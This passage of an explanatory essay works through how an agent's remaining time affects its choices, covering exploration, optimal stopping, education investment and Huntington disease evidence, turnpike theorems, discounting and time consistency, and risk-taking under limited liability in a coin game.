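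With four tries left, if the new method succeeds on the first, the other three are worth 2.067 instead of 1.8. The chance of success is one half, so this possible gain adds 0.133 to the expected total, which is more than the 0.1 the agent expects to lose by using the new method on the first try. The agent should start with the new method, for an expected total of 2.433 instead of 2.40, even though its best estimate is that the new method is worse.

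| Tries left | Known method throughout | New method first | Known success rate at which the agent would be indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.133 | 55.6% |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.783 | 59.1% |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.433 | 61.6% |

The last column covers known methods with any success rate, not just 60%. On its last try, an agent should use the new method only if the known one succeeds less than half the time. With four tries left, it should use the new method even if the known one succeeds 61% of the time. The amount above 50% is how much of its chance of success on the current try an agent should be willing to give up to learn about the new method.

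An agent with a very long life could learn the new method's success rate almost exactly and then use the better of the two methods. There is a 60% chance that the new method is worse than the known one, and the agent then gets 0.6 per try. There is a 40% chance that it is better, and the agent then gets 0.8 per try on average. The overall average is 0.68 per try, so exploration can add at most about 13% to the agent's rewards, however long it lives.

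An agent explores only if it is uncertain. If it were sure that the new method succeeded exactly half the time, it would never use that method, even with a million tries left. If the known method succeeded only 45% of the time, the agent would use the new one even on its last try, when it could no longer use anything it learned. So an agent that tries something new doesn't necessarily expect to live long.

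Remaining time also makes no difference when the agent gets the same information whatever it does. In Hutter's digit-guessing example, the agent sees each digit whether or not it guessed correctly, so it has no reason to make a worse guess to learn more.

### Accepting or refusing an offer

An agent selling a house or looking for a job faces a similar choice between taking what is available and waiting for something better. Suppose it receives one offer per step, and each offer is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The agent can accept only one offer and can't return to one it has refused.

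If the agent refuses the second-last offer, it will have to take the last one, which is worth 0.5 on average. It should therefore accept the second-last offer if it is above 0.5. For earlier offers, let v be the expected result of refusing and continuing to search. The agent accepts any offer above v, so before it sees the present offer, its expected result is

v · v + (1 − v) · (1 + v)/2 = (1 + v²)/2.

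The first term covers offers below v, which the agent refuses, and the second covers offers above v, whose average value is halfway between v and 1. Starting from 0.5, the formula gives 0.625, then 0.695. With three offers still to come, the agent should accept anything above 0.695; with two, anything above 0.625; and with one, anything above 0.5. It should accept the final offer whatever its value. The threshold falls because the agent has fewer chances left to replace an offer it refuses, not because the offers get worse.

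Many offers lose value as the agent waits. A job that pays x per step until the end of the worker's life is worth less when fewer steps remain, so a worker who refuses it gives up a step's pay as well as the offer. The same backward induction gives much lower thresholds for accepting such offers.

| Further offers to come | Accept a single payment above | Accept a job with pay per step above |
|---|---|---|
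| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.422 |
| 9 | 0.850 | 0.605 |

A worker should refuse a job at 0.6 with ten steps left but accept one at 0.43 with four steps left. If the agent could return at no cost to earlier offers of a single payment, it would wait until the end and choose the best one, so it would have no threshold.

### Waiting for a faster computer

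If equipment improves quickly enough, an agent can get more done by waiting before it starts. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when this is true for scientists with a fixed budget and one large calculation to run, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law, and that the scientists buy one computer and keep it until the calculation ends.

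Let N be the number of months the calculation would take on a computer bought today. If the scientists wait s months before buying, it finishes after

s + N · 2^(−s/18)

months. The first term grows with the delay, and the second shrinks because the new computer is faster. The total is lowest at a delay of

s* = 26 · ln(N/26),

where ln is the natural logarithm and 26 is the rounded value of 18/ln 2, the number of months in which computing power grows by a factor of about 2.72. If the calculation takes less than 26 months on a present computer, the scientists should start at once. If it takes 41.2 months, they should wait for 12 months, buy a computer and finish 26 months later. They finish 3.25 months earlier than if they had started at once, and as Gottbrath and colleagues point out, they also have the year of waiting free.

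The payback condition gives nearly the same threshold. Waiting one month makes the computer 3.9% faster, and a one-step investment that raises output by 3.9% has a payback time of 26.5 months. The two thresholds differ slightly because the delay formula treats time as continuous.

Gottbrath and colleagues set no deadline for the calculation. Suppose instead that an agent has T months left and wants to complete as much computation as possible in that time. If it waits s months before starting, it completes (T − s) · 2^(s/18) units of work, where one unit is a month's work for a present computer. This is highest when T − s = 26, so the agent should start computing when it has 26 months left, or immediately if it has less.

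| Months left | Best wait, in months | Work completed after the best wait | Work completed by starting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 36 | 10 | 38 | 36 |
| 60 | 34 | 96 | 60 |
| 120 | 94 | 970 | 120 |

If the agent has to finish one particular calculation, its end date sets both a minimum and a maximum delay. For example, an agent with 40 months left can't finish the 41.2-month calculation if it buys a computer now. It can finish if it waits between about 2.5 and 23 months, but after that even the faster computer would need more time than the agent has left. An agent that starts with less than about 38 months can't finish no matter when it buys.

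These results depend on steady progress in hardware. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the argument for waiting, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) describe it as already breaking down in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. If computing power at a given price doubled every 36 months instead of 18, the threshold for waiting would rise from 26 months to 52, so the scientists with the 41.2-month calculation should start at once.

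Long waits are particularly vulnerable to progress stopping. Suppose the agent with 120 months left plans to wait for 94 of them, and progress stops after 36, when computers are four times as fast as at the start. If the agent keeps to its plan, it completes 104 units of work, fewer than the 120 it would have completed by starting immediately. If it notices that progress has stopped and starts computing then, it completes 336. As in the chess match, most of the benefit comes from reacting to events.

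More computation may also add little to the result. Thompson and colleagues found that steady improvements in areas such as weather prediction and computer chess needed exponential increases in computing power. If each doubling of the work improves the result by the same amount, the agent with 60 months left gains only about two-thirds of that amount by waiting 34 months. It would then have a strong reason to start early if it also valued having some results before the end.

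### Education and the length of working life

Among investments, economists have tested the effect of remaining time most directly for education. They call the skills and knowledge that raise what a person can earn "human capital". *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings* (Ben-Porath, 1967) models a person who knows when their working life will end and divides each period between earning and learning. The person aims to maximize total earnings, discounted for interest, minus the cost of learning.

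If one unit of human capital earns w a year, interest and the deterioration of skills together take away a share q of its value each year, and the person has T years left, an additional unit is worth

(w/q) · (1 − e^(−qT)).

At q = 5%, a unit that earns 1 a year is worth 19.0 with 60 working years left, 17.3 with 40, 12.6 with 20 and 4.4 with 5. Shortening a working life from 60 years to 40 reduces the value of learning by only 9%, while shortening it from 20 years to 5 reduces it by 65%. The value is zero at the end of working life, and would stay at 20 if working life never ended.

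The person should learn until the next unit of human capital costs as much as it is worth. Ben-Porath assumed that this cost starts at zero and rises the more a person tries to learn at once. People in his model therefore learn less and less as they approach the end, but stop only when they reach it. The agent with a single ten-step investment, by contrast, either makes it or doesn't. Young people may learn full time and earn nothing, because they have little human capital to work with and many years in which to use more.

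Ben-Porath also considered parents deciding on a child's education. If they count only the years the child will live at home, they invest less because their horizon is shorter, even though the child's working life is unchanged.

People get most of their education when they are young, but this is weak evidence for the model because older people may learn more slowly, have families to support or have fewer courses open to them. A better test compares people of the same age who expect working lives of different lengths.

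Hazan (2007), in *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Input*, added leisure to Ben-Porath's model and concluded that a longer life increases investment in human capital only if people also work more over their lifetimes. He compared generations of American men born between 1840 and 1970 and showed that lifetime work did not rise as lives grew longer. He also found signs of the same pattern in Western Europe. On this evidence, longer lives did not cause the rise in schooling through Ben-Porath's mechanism.

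Cervellati and Sunde (2013), in *Life Expectancy, Schooling, and Lifetime Labor Supply*, disputed this condition. In their model, the chance of survival varies with age, and an increase in lifetime work is neither necessary nor sufficient for a longer life to increase schooling. Survival during the working years matters most. For American men born between 1840 and 1930, they found evidence that the benefits of schooling had risen relative to its costs, and calculated that a realistic improvement in survival could increase schooling while reducing lifetime hours of work.

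The payback condition helps explain how both can happen. If people work a third fewer hours each year, both r and r′ fall by a third, and the payback time stays the same. Suppose an investment in education takes 45 years to pay back. A person who works 3,000 hours a year for 40 years, a total of 120,000 hours, would not recover the investment, but one who works 2,000 hours a year for 50 years, a total of 100,000, would. Lifetime hours are therefore a poor substitute for T. Generations also differ in wages, the cost of schooling and much else, so even a correct measure of T would not isolate its effect.

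### People who learn that they will die early

Huntington disease is a closer comparison. This inherited disorder gradually damages movement, thinking and mental health, and each child of an affected parent has about a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. As Vazquez, Lin and colleagues explain in *Higher educational attainment in Huntington disease families* (2026), carriers with a typical form of the mutation usually develop symptoms between the ages of 30 and 50, and most die within 10 to 20 years after movement problems begin. A genetic test can identify carriers before symptoms appear.

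Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who began with the same risk of Huntington's disease, some of whom turned out to carry the mutation. Carriers completed less education and less job training. The study estimated that a 10% shorter life expectancy reduces college attendance by about 10% (an elasticity of about 1.0). It also examined cancer screening and smoking. Quitting smoking takes effort now, and the benefits come mainly in later decades, which a carrier may not live to see.

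An article in Chicago magazine quotes more detailed figures from a draft of the study. Among people who had taken a genetic test, carriers averaged 14.3 years of schooling, compared with 15.03 for non-carriers, and 36% of carriers had completed a bachelor's degree, compared with 63% of non-carriers. These figures are not adjusted for other differences between the groups. People who developed symptoms between the ages of 20 and 30 were about 27 percentage points less likely to report job training for advancement than people with no symptoms by 40.

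Compared with people who had no symptoms by age 30, those whose symptoms began between 15 and 18 were less likely to start college and much less likely to finish. Those whose symptoms began between 19 and 28 were just as likely to start college but less likely to finish. The payback condition implies this for people who discover during their studies that they have less time than they thought.

A rough calculation suggests that a shorter working life could change whether a degree is worth taking. If a degree takes four years and raises earnings by 25%, its payback time is 20 years, ignoring fees and interest. An 18-year-old has 47 years left if they will work until 65, but only 22 if they will have to stop at 40. At an interest rate of 3%, the degree still pays off over 47 years but not over 22.

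But the disease changes more than T. Vazquez and colleagues note that problems with thinking and mental health can appear one to two decades before problems with movement. These could make studying slower, which raises k, or reduce how much a degree adds to earnings, which reduces r′. Either would discourage education even in someone who expected to live to 90. Distress after a diagnosis could also interrupt studies. The strongest evidence for an effect of T therefore comes from carriers who learned their status from a test while they still seemed well, though even they may have had unrecognised early symptoms.

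Family circumstances are another possible explanation, because a parent who falls ill early may need care and lose income while the children are at school. Vazquez and colleagues studied 14,392 adults with one affected parent. Participants whose parent's symptoms began at 45 or later had 2.35 times the odds of finishing upper-secondary school of those whose parent's symptoms began before 25, although the raw percentages differed little (84.5% compared with 80.7%).

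This shouldn't bias a comparison of carriers with non-carriers much, because siblings share the ill parent and chance determines which of them inherits the mutation. It is a bigger problem for comparisons between carriers whose symptoms begin early and those whose symptoms begin late. The mutation is a repeated stretch of DNA, and a longer repeat tends to bring earlier symptoms. Parents pass the repeat on, so people with early symptoms are also more likely to have had a parent who fell ill early.

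Vazquez and colleagues also found that participants with the typical form of the mutation had 16% lower odds of finishing upper-secondary school than participants without it. Most people finish at about 18, and ethical guidance discourages predictive testing of children, so few of these carriers could have known their status. This suggests that something other than a known shorter life reduces carriers' education. However, the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers excluded cases with onset before 20 and adjusted for whether participants lived in a city, town or village. Only 14% of participants had a normal repeat length, compared with about half expected from inheritance alone, so the volunteers were not a random sample of affected families.

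The Huntington evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect more strongly than its size. Even by the draft's own estimate, longer lives account for only 6 to 20% of the growth in American college attendance, depending on the period. A better study would compare carriers who know their status with carriers of the same age and repeat length who don't, because only those who know can plan for a shorter life. It would still have to allow for people choosing whether to be tested, since those who want to plan their lives may be the most likely to take the test.

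## Long, uncertain and moving horizons

In Ben-Porath's model, learning is worth almost as much to a person with 40 working years left as to one with 60, but far less to a person with 5 than to one with 20. In many decisions, an agent likewise acts differently when its end is near, while agents far from their ends often act alike. The pattern has exceptions, and it depends on the agent knowing when it will stop and planning up to that point.

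### When extra time stops changing the decision

Suppose an agent can do maintenance at the start of each step. One round uses 1 unit and raises output by 0.3 units in that step and every later one. With T steps left, a round returns 0.3T units, which is 1.2 with four steps left and 0.9 with three. The agent should therefore do maintenance at every step until three are left, then stop.

An agent with 20 steps does maintenance for the first 17, and an agent with 1,000 steps does it for the first 997. Both make the same choices for the first 17 steps, although the first round of maintenance gives the short-lived agent a net gain of 5 units and the long-lived agent 299. Adding a terminal value changes only the last few steps. If each round of maintenance leaves behind something worth 0.5 to the agent's objective, the agent skips maintenance only in its last step.

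The available options determine how long a life must be before extra time stops mattering. If a round of maintenance took 100 units, it would be worth doing only with at least 334 steps left. The agent with 1,000 steps would start maintenance immediately, and the agent with 20 would never do any.

Economists call results of this kind turnpike theorems, after an American word for a toll motorway. A driver on a long trip detours to reach the motorway, stays on it for most of the distance and leaves it near the destination, but may not use it at all on a short trip. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) surveys the mathematics of a wide class of long control problems in which the best path stays close to a steady state for most of the time, wherever it starts and ends. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) separates this classical result for finite lifetimes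 from later ones about agents that live forever and discount the future.

Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, proves a version for the finite-horizon Bellman equation with discounting. It has three conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full amount, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.
- The terminal value of each state is the same for every lifetime.

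Let V∞(s) be the highest total available from state s to an agent that never stops, and let D*(s) be the set of actions that achieve it. There is a number K* such that, when more than K* steps are left, every best action in state s belongs to D*(s). If D*(s) contains only one action for each state, all agents with more than K* steps left follow the same policy.

The proof compares Δ, the smallest loss an endless agent can suffer by taking one wrong action, with the largest difference between V(T, s) and V∞(s) across states. Δ is above zero because there are finitely many states and actions. The difference is multiplied by at most γ with each additional step of remaining time. Once it is below Δ/2, it is too small to make a wrong action better than a right one.

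The same argument gives an upper limit for K*. If G is the largest difference between the terminal value and V∞, then K* is at most about

ln(2G/Δ) / ln(1/γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1, no terminal value and γ = 0.95, G is at most 20. If every wrong action lowers the discounted return by at least 0.1, K* is at most 117, so an agent with 200 steps left chooses from the same set of actions as one with 200,000. With γ = 0.99, the limit on K* rises to 757.

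Without discounting, V usually grows without limit as T rises, so this proof fails. Piunovskiy's theorem instead requires that, once T is large, one more step of life adds almost the same amount to V in every state. An agent far enough from its end then chooses only actions that give the highest average reward per step over an endless life. The requirement holds if the agent, wherever it starts and whatever it does, has a positive chance of being in one particular state after a fixed number of steps, which also makes the effects of early choices fade.

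### When the length keeps mattering

Hutter's holiday example does not meet these conditions, because the number of days worked can grow without limit. The more days an agent has, the longer it works before its holiday, just as the agent that could repeat a ten-step investment kept investing for longer when it had more time. In both cases, long-lived agents with different lifetimes start to behave differently long before they near the end of their lives.

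Long-lived agents can also disagree when their options tie on long-run average pay. Suppose a courier must choose one client for the rest of its life. A bakery pays 2 units every other day, starting today. A florist pays 1 unit every day, plus a bonus of 0.5 today. Over T days, the florist pays T + 0.5, while the bakery pays T + 1 if T is odd and T if T is even. A courier with 1,000 days left should therefore choose the florist, and one with 1,001 should choose the bakery.

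The best choice keeps alternating between the two clients however long the life is, because both pay an average of 1 unit a day. Piunovskiy warns that when decisions tie in the endless problem, each can be wrong for some arbitrarily long lifetimes. But choosing the wrong client costs the courier only 0.5 units in total. Discounting breaks the tie because the bakery pays slightly earlier. With γ = 0.99, every courier with more than 527 days left should choose the bakery.

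*Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) studies agents whose only aim is to reach a target before time runs out. In one example, an ordinary attempt succeeds half the time. The agent can also make one special attempt, which succeeds three-quarters of the time but, if it fails, leaves the agent idle for the next step. A special attempt followed by an idle step fails with probability 1/4, the same as two ordinary attempts, so using it early gains nothing. In the last step, the agent has no next step to lose, so the special attempt halves its chance of failure.

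For every finite lifetime, the best plan is to make ordinary attempts and save the special one for the last step. Agents with different lifetimes therefore act alike until their last step, but no policy that ignores the remaining time is best for every lifetime. An agent that knows only that its life will be long has no best plan. If it plans the special attempt for step 50, it benefits only if its life ends at step 50. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that for every plan, including those that use chance, some other plan does better for all sufficiently long lifetimes.

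In another of their examples, the agent chooses once between two methods. A steady method succeeds with probability 0.11 at each step, while a fast-start method succeeds with probability 0.5 at the first step and 0.1 at each later one. With ten steps left, the fast start succeeds 81% of the time and the steady method 69%. The steady method is better only when at least 53 steps remain, and at 53 steps both succeed about 99.8% of the time. The best choice depends on T, the number of steps left, but when T is long, misjudging it barely reduces the agent's chance of success.

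### A constant chance of ending

Many agents know only that they might stop at any time. Suppose an agent survives from each step to the next with probability γ, whatever its age, and its terminal value is zero. It receives a reward planned for t steps from now only if it survives t times in a row, which has probability γ^t. Its expected total is therefore

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward in the present step. An agent that lives forever and multiplies the weight of a reward by γ for each step of delay has exactly the same objective. This weighting is called geometric discounting, and Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give the chance of dying as one justification for it.

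The agent is certain to live through the present step, reaches the next with probability γ, the one after with probability γ², and so on. Its expected lifetime is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is 20 steps for γ = 0.95 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. If the agent is still running after 500 steps, its expected remaining time is the same as at the start. Its Bellman equation therefore contains no T:

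V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ].

The agent chooses the same action whenever it is in the same state, so it has no final phase. With γ = 0.95, a round of maintenance returns an expected 0.3 · 20 = 6 units, so the agent does maintenance at every step, including its last. An agent that knew it had 20 steps would stop after 17. Over the same 20 steps, the agent that doesn't know wastes only 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.2 units, because its last three rounds use one unit each and return 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

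If the agent's objective includes a terminal value, we add (1 − γ) · R(s′) to γ · V(s′) inside the sum. An agent with a known lifetime can often ignore its terminal value until near the end, but this agent has to consider it at every step.

An expected lifetime of 20 steps is also very different from a fixed lifetime of 20 steps. With γ = 0.95, about half of such agents stop within 14 steps, and 36% live beyond 20. These agents have no final phase because their chance of stopping is constant and their lifetime has no upper limit. If an agent also knew that it would stop after 30 steps at the latest, it should skip maintenance in the last three of those steps. The absence of a final phase also affects whether agents can sustain cooperation.

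An agent may not know its probability of surviving each step either. Suppose it considers 0.5 and 0.99 equally likely. Its expected lifetime at the start is (2 + 100)/2 = 51 steps. Surviving five steps is strong evidence for 0.99 and raises its expected remaining time to about 97 steps. This agent has more reason to invest as it gets older, whereas an agent with a known lifetime has less.

### Spending and insurance when the end is uncertain

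The economist Menahem Yaari applied this reasoning to saving in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965). He showed that the risk of death acts as an extra discount on future spending, so a person who doesn't care about leaving money behind spends more now. He also showed that annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives, can cancel this effect.

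The agent with a fixed stock illustrates both results. Suppose it has 1,000 units, receives a value of √c from spending c units in a step, and places no value on what is left when it dies. If it knows it has 20 steps, it spends 50 units in each. If instead it survives each step with probability γ = 0.95, its best policy is to spend a fraction 1 − γ², or 9.75%, of its remaining stock at each step. It spends more early because it may not be there later, but it can't spend everything because it may live a long time. On average, it leaves 316 units unspent.

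An annuity solves this problem by pooling the stocks of many such agents. About 5% of the members stop at each step, and the survivors share what they leave. Each unit a survivor keeps for the next step therefore becomes 1/0.95, or about 1.053 units. The agent can then spend 50 units in every step for as long as it lives.

| Situation | Spending in the first step | Later spending | Expected total value |
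|---|---|---|---|
| Known lifetime of 20 steps | 50 | 50 | 141 |
| Expected lifetime of 20 steps, no annuity | 97.5 | falls by 9.75% a step | 101 |
| Expected lifetime of 20 steps, fair annuity | 50 | 50 | 141 |

Uncertainty reduces this agent's expected total by 28%, and the annuity recovers all of that loss. It does so only because its price is fair, which a real insurer can't match because it has costs to cover. If the agent valued what it left behind, the unspent units would not be a complete loss, and it would have less reason to buy an annuity.

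### How far ahead the weights reach

Even an agent that counts all future rewards may give almost no weight to distant ones. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) measures this with the effective horizon, the number of steps ahead that contain half the total weight. For a known lifetime without discounting, the effective horizon is half the remaining time, so it shrinks as the agent ages. For geometric discounting, it is ln 2 / ln(1/γ) at every age, or about 13.5 steps for γ = 0.95. If the weight of a reward at step k is 1/(k(k + 1)), the effective horizon at step k is k steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages.

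A geometric agent with γ = 0.95 values 1,000 units of reward 200 steps away at 0.035 units now. This is correct if the agent really has a 5% chance of stopping at each step, since it will probably never receive the reward. But programmers also use discount factors to simplify calculations and keep infinite sums finite. A program with γ = 0.95 that runs for a million steps still acts as if it had a 5% chance of stopping at each one, so an observer could infer its discount factor from its choices but not its expected lifetime.

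### Plans over a moving window

Some agents always look the same number of steps ahead, such as a chess program with a fixed search depth or a firm that each quarter plans for the next four. Lattimore and Hutter call this a constant horizon. At each step, an agent with a constant horizon of H gives equal weight to rewards in the present step and the next H − 1 steps, and ignores all later rewards.

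In their example, an agent can collect a single reward at any step and receives nothing afterwards. The reward at step t is t/(t + 1), so it is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3. With a moving horizon of H = 2, the agent compares collecting 1/2 now with collecting 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At step 2, it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at the next step, so it waits again. It waits forever and receives nothing, although at every step it plans to collect the reward at the next one.

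A longer window doesn't help, because the agent always plans to collect the reward at the far end of the window, which moves forward with each step. With a known lifetime of m steps, the best time to collect is always step m. When that step arrives, waiting longer would yield nothing, so the agent collects m/(m + 1).

An agent with geometric discounting weighs the growth of the reward against the loss from delay. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, waiting t steps and then collecting is worth 0.95^t · (t + 1)/(t + 2). This is highest at t = 3, so the agent waits three steps and collects at step 4.

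| Agent | Step at which it collects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moving window of 2 or 100 steps | never | 0 |
| Known lifetime of 2 steps | 2 | 0.667 |
| Known lifetime of 20 steps | 20 | 0.952 |
| Known lifetime of 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| Geometric discounting, γ = 0.95 | 4 | 0.800 |
| Endless life, no discounting | never | 0 |

An agent with an endless life and no discounting also waits forever, because it can always do better by waiting another step. Hutter showed this with a nearly identical example. A moving window does no harm here if the agent has a finite life and notices the end once it falls within the window. An agent with H = 2 and 20 steps to live waits until step 20, sees that no later step exists and collects 0.952.

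The agent with the moving window fails because it is not time-consistent: it abandons its earlier plan without having learned anything new. Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly when this can happen. Let w_k(t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a constant c_k such that

w_k(t) = c_k · w_1(t) for all t ≥ k.

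A time-consistent agent may rescale all its remaining weights as it ages, but it can't change their proportions. With H = 2, an agent at step 1 gives weights of 1 and 0 to the rewards at steps 2 and 3. At step 2 it gives both a weight of 1, and no constant turns the first pair into the second.

An agent with a known lifetime gives weight 1 to every step up to m, whatever its age, so it passes the test. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives its agents a fixed finite lifetime for this reason. An agent that weights rewards by its chance of being alive to receive them also passes, even if that chance changes with age, because surviving to step k divides all later survival probabilities by the same number and leaves their proportions unchanged.

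If a reward's weight depends only on the length of the delay, geometric discounting is the only time-consistent choice, a result that Lattimore and Hutter credit to Strotz. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day. Hyperbolic discounting can produce this reversal. It gives a reward d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κd), where the constant κ sets how quickly the weight falls.

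An agent that knows it will change its mind can plan around its future choices. In the growing-reward example with H = 2, suppose the agent expects to collect the reward at every even step if it hasn't already. At an odd step, waiting one step gives it a larger reward, so it waits. At an even step, it expects that if it waits now, it will wait again at the next step, and the reward will then fall outside its current window, so it collects. The agent gets 2/3 at step 2 instead of nothing.

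But collecting at every odd step is an equally stable pattern, and it gives only 1/2. The agent at step 1 can choose between the two patterns, but in more complicated problems it may be unclear which one it will follow later. Lattimore and Hutter therefore recommend time-consistent weights, which avoid the problem. They also show that small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors, cause only small losses, and suggest that fixed-depth search works in most games because few games reward endless delay.

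Moving windows are common in finance. The Basel II banking rules, an example given by Cohen and Elliott (2018) in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, measure market risk over the next ten days and credit risk over the next year. Cohen and Elliott show that investment decisions based on such a window are not time-consistent in general. Investors could try to allow for what they will decide tomorrow, but tomorrow's window ends a day later than today's, so allowing for each later decision in turn would extend a short window into the distant future.

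An agent can sometimes change its plan without harm. Cohen and Elliott call a plan dependable if the investor's later changes never lower its value as measured at the start, and they prove that plans in their investment model are dependable under certain assumptions. The agent's first plan in the growing-reward example isn't dependable, because later changes reduce its value from 2/3 to zero.

### Simulations of different discount functions

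In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested several kinds of discounting on a simulated agent. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 immediately or work towards a reward of 1,000, which required six steps in a row without the small reward. The agent knew these rules in advance and chose its actions with an approximate search, usually ten steps deep. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792, and always working for the large one earned 33,000.

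| Discounting | Setting | Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ of 0.4 or less | always took the small reward | 792 |
| Geometric | γ of 0.6 or more | always worked for the large reward | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 | planned to work for the large reward, but took the small one | 792 |
| Power, with weight 1/t^1.01 at step t | one setting | took the small reward for about 100 steps, then worked for the large one more and more often | 15,412 |

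With γ = 0.5, the geometric agent switched between the two rewards, which Lamont and colleagues attribute to errors in the approximate search. No geometric agent departed from its previous plan at any setting, but the hyperbolic agent with κ = 1.8 did so at all 200 steps. Each time, it planned to take one more small reward and then begin the six steps of work, so it kept procrastinating as the agent with the two-step window did.

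The geometric results agree with the theory, since the formula puts the switch between the two rewards at a γ of roughly 0.4. The other results don't fit the published formulas. A larger κ should make an agent less patient, but Lamont and colleagues report that agents worked for the large reward only when κ was above 1.8. At κ = 1.8, the formula makes the large reward worth roughly 100 units at the start of the six steps, while six small rewards are worth at most 24, so the agent should have started work immediately. The power agent should also have started at its first step, when the large reward is worth about 160 units. The simulation illustrates endless procrastination, but it is poor evidence about which hyperbolic or power settings produce it.

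## Risk-taking when time and resources run short

An agent may have to stop early because it runs out of resources. A trader who loses all their capital can't keep trading, even with years of work ahead. The trader's choices affect how long they can trade, whereas an agent with a constant chance of stopping can't change that chance. When an agent can run out of resources, how much risk it should take depends on both the time and the resources it has left.

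### A budget that can run out

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent with a budget b and at most T steps left. The agent adds each reward to its budget. If a loss equals or exceeds the budget, the budget falls to zero and the process stops. The model extends *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022), in which an agent has to stay solvent while it learns the odds of each option. In the 2025 model, the agent already knows the odds.

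An agent with $1 that makes a loss of $10 can lose only its $1. The other $9 doesn't count in its objective, whoever has to pay it. This is limited liability, the rule that protects shareholders from the debts of a bankrupt company. If R is the reward before this limit, the agent's value function is

V(T, b) = max over a of [ E[max(−b, R)] + Σ p(b′ | b, a) · V(T − 1, b′) ],

where the sum runs only over budgets b′ above zero.

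The first term is the expected reward in the present step, which favours gambles because the agent gets all of a large gain but bears only part of a large loss. The second term is the value of surviving. An agent that runs out of money gets none of the later rewards, so this term favours caution. When little time is left, the agent has few later rewards to lose. The objective includes no preference for risk, since the agent only maximises its expected total reward.

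### The coin game

Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate the two forces with a game. An agent starts with $1 and chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so its average payoff is zero. An agent that had to pay its debts would always choose silver. But an agent with $1 can lose only $1, so its average payoff from the gold coin is (10 − 1)/2 = $4.50.

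Suppose three rounds are left. If the agent chooses silver first, it has $2 and two rounds left. Its best plan is then to use each coin once, which gives it $13 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $6.50 on average.

If the agent chooses gold first, half the time it has $11 with two rounds left, and otherwise it has nothing. With $11, it should choose gold again. If it wins, it has $21, and a silver coin in the last round brings that to $22. If it loses, it has $1, and choosing gold in the last round leaves it with $5.50 on average. These two outcomes average $13.75, compared with $13 from choosing silver twice. Choosing gold first is therefore worth half of $13.75, or $6.875, which is more than $6.50.

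With ten rounds left, a win on the first gold coin brings the agent to $11, and nine silver coins then bring it to $20. It wins only half the time, so starting with gold is worth $10 on average. Ten silver coins bring it to $11 for certain, so it should start with silver.

The next table separates the two terms of the value equation. It shows expected gains, so the starting $1 has to be added to get the agent's final wealth.

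| Rounds left | First coin | Gain this round | Gain in later rounds | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | gold | 4.50 | 1.375 | 5.875 |
| 3 | silver | 1 | 4.50 | 5.50 |
| 10 | gold | 4.50 | 4.50 | 9 |
| 10 | silver | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Limited liability makes the gold coin worth $3.50 more than silver in the first round, whether the game has three rounds or ten. But the agent puts larger later gains at risk in the longer game. Backward induction for each game length shows where the agent's choice changes.

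| Rounds left | Final wealth, silver first | Final wealth, gold first | Best first coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.50 | gold |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | either |
| 3 | 6.50 | 6.875 | gold |
| 4 | 7.25 | 7.25 | either |
| 5 | 7.625 | 7.719 | gold |
| 6 | 8.063 | 8.063 | either |
| 7 | 8.50 | 8.50 | either |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | either |
| 9 | 10 | 9.50 | silver |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | silver |

Gold is strictly better only with one, three or five rounds left, and with five its advantage is less than ten cents. In the two-round game, for example, the agent gets $12 half the time and nothing otherwise whether it chooses silver then gold or gold then silver, so the order makes no difference.

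An agent that chooses silver at first may still gamble later. In a 12-round game, an agent that starts with $1 should choose silver ten times, which brings it to $11 with two rounds left, and then choose gold. This gives it an expected final wealth of $13.75, compared with $13 if it chooses silver every time. The best policy also ends with a gamble in games of 13, 14 and 15 rounds. In games of 16 rounds or more, the agent should choose silver every time.

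### When an agent plays safe and when it gambles

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. Each version gives sufficient but not necessary conditions for a kind of behaviour.

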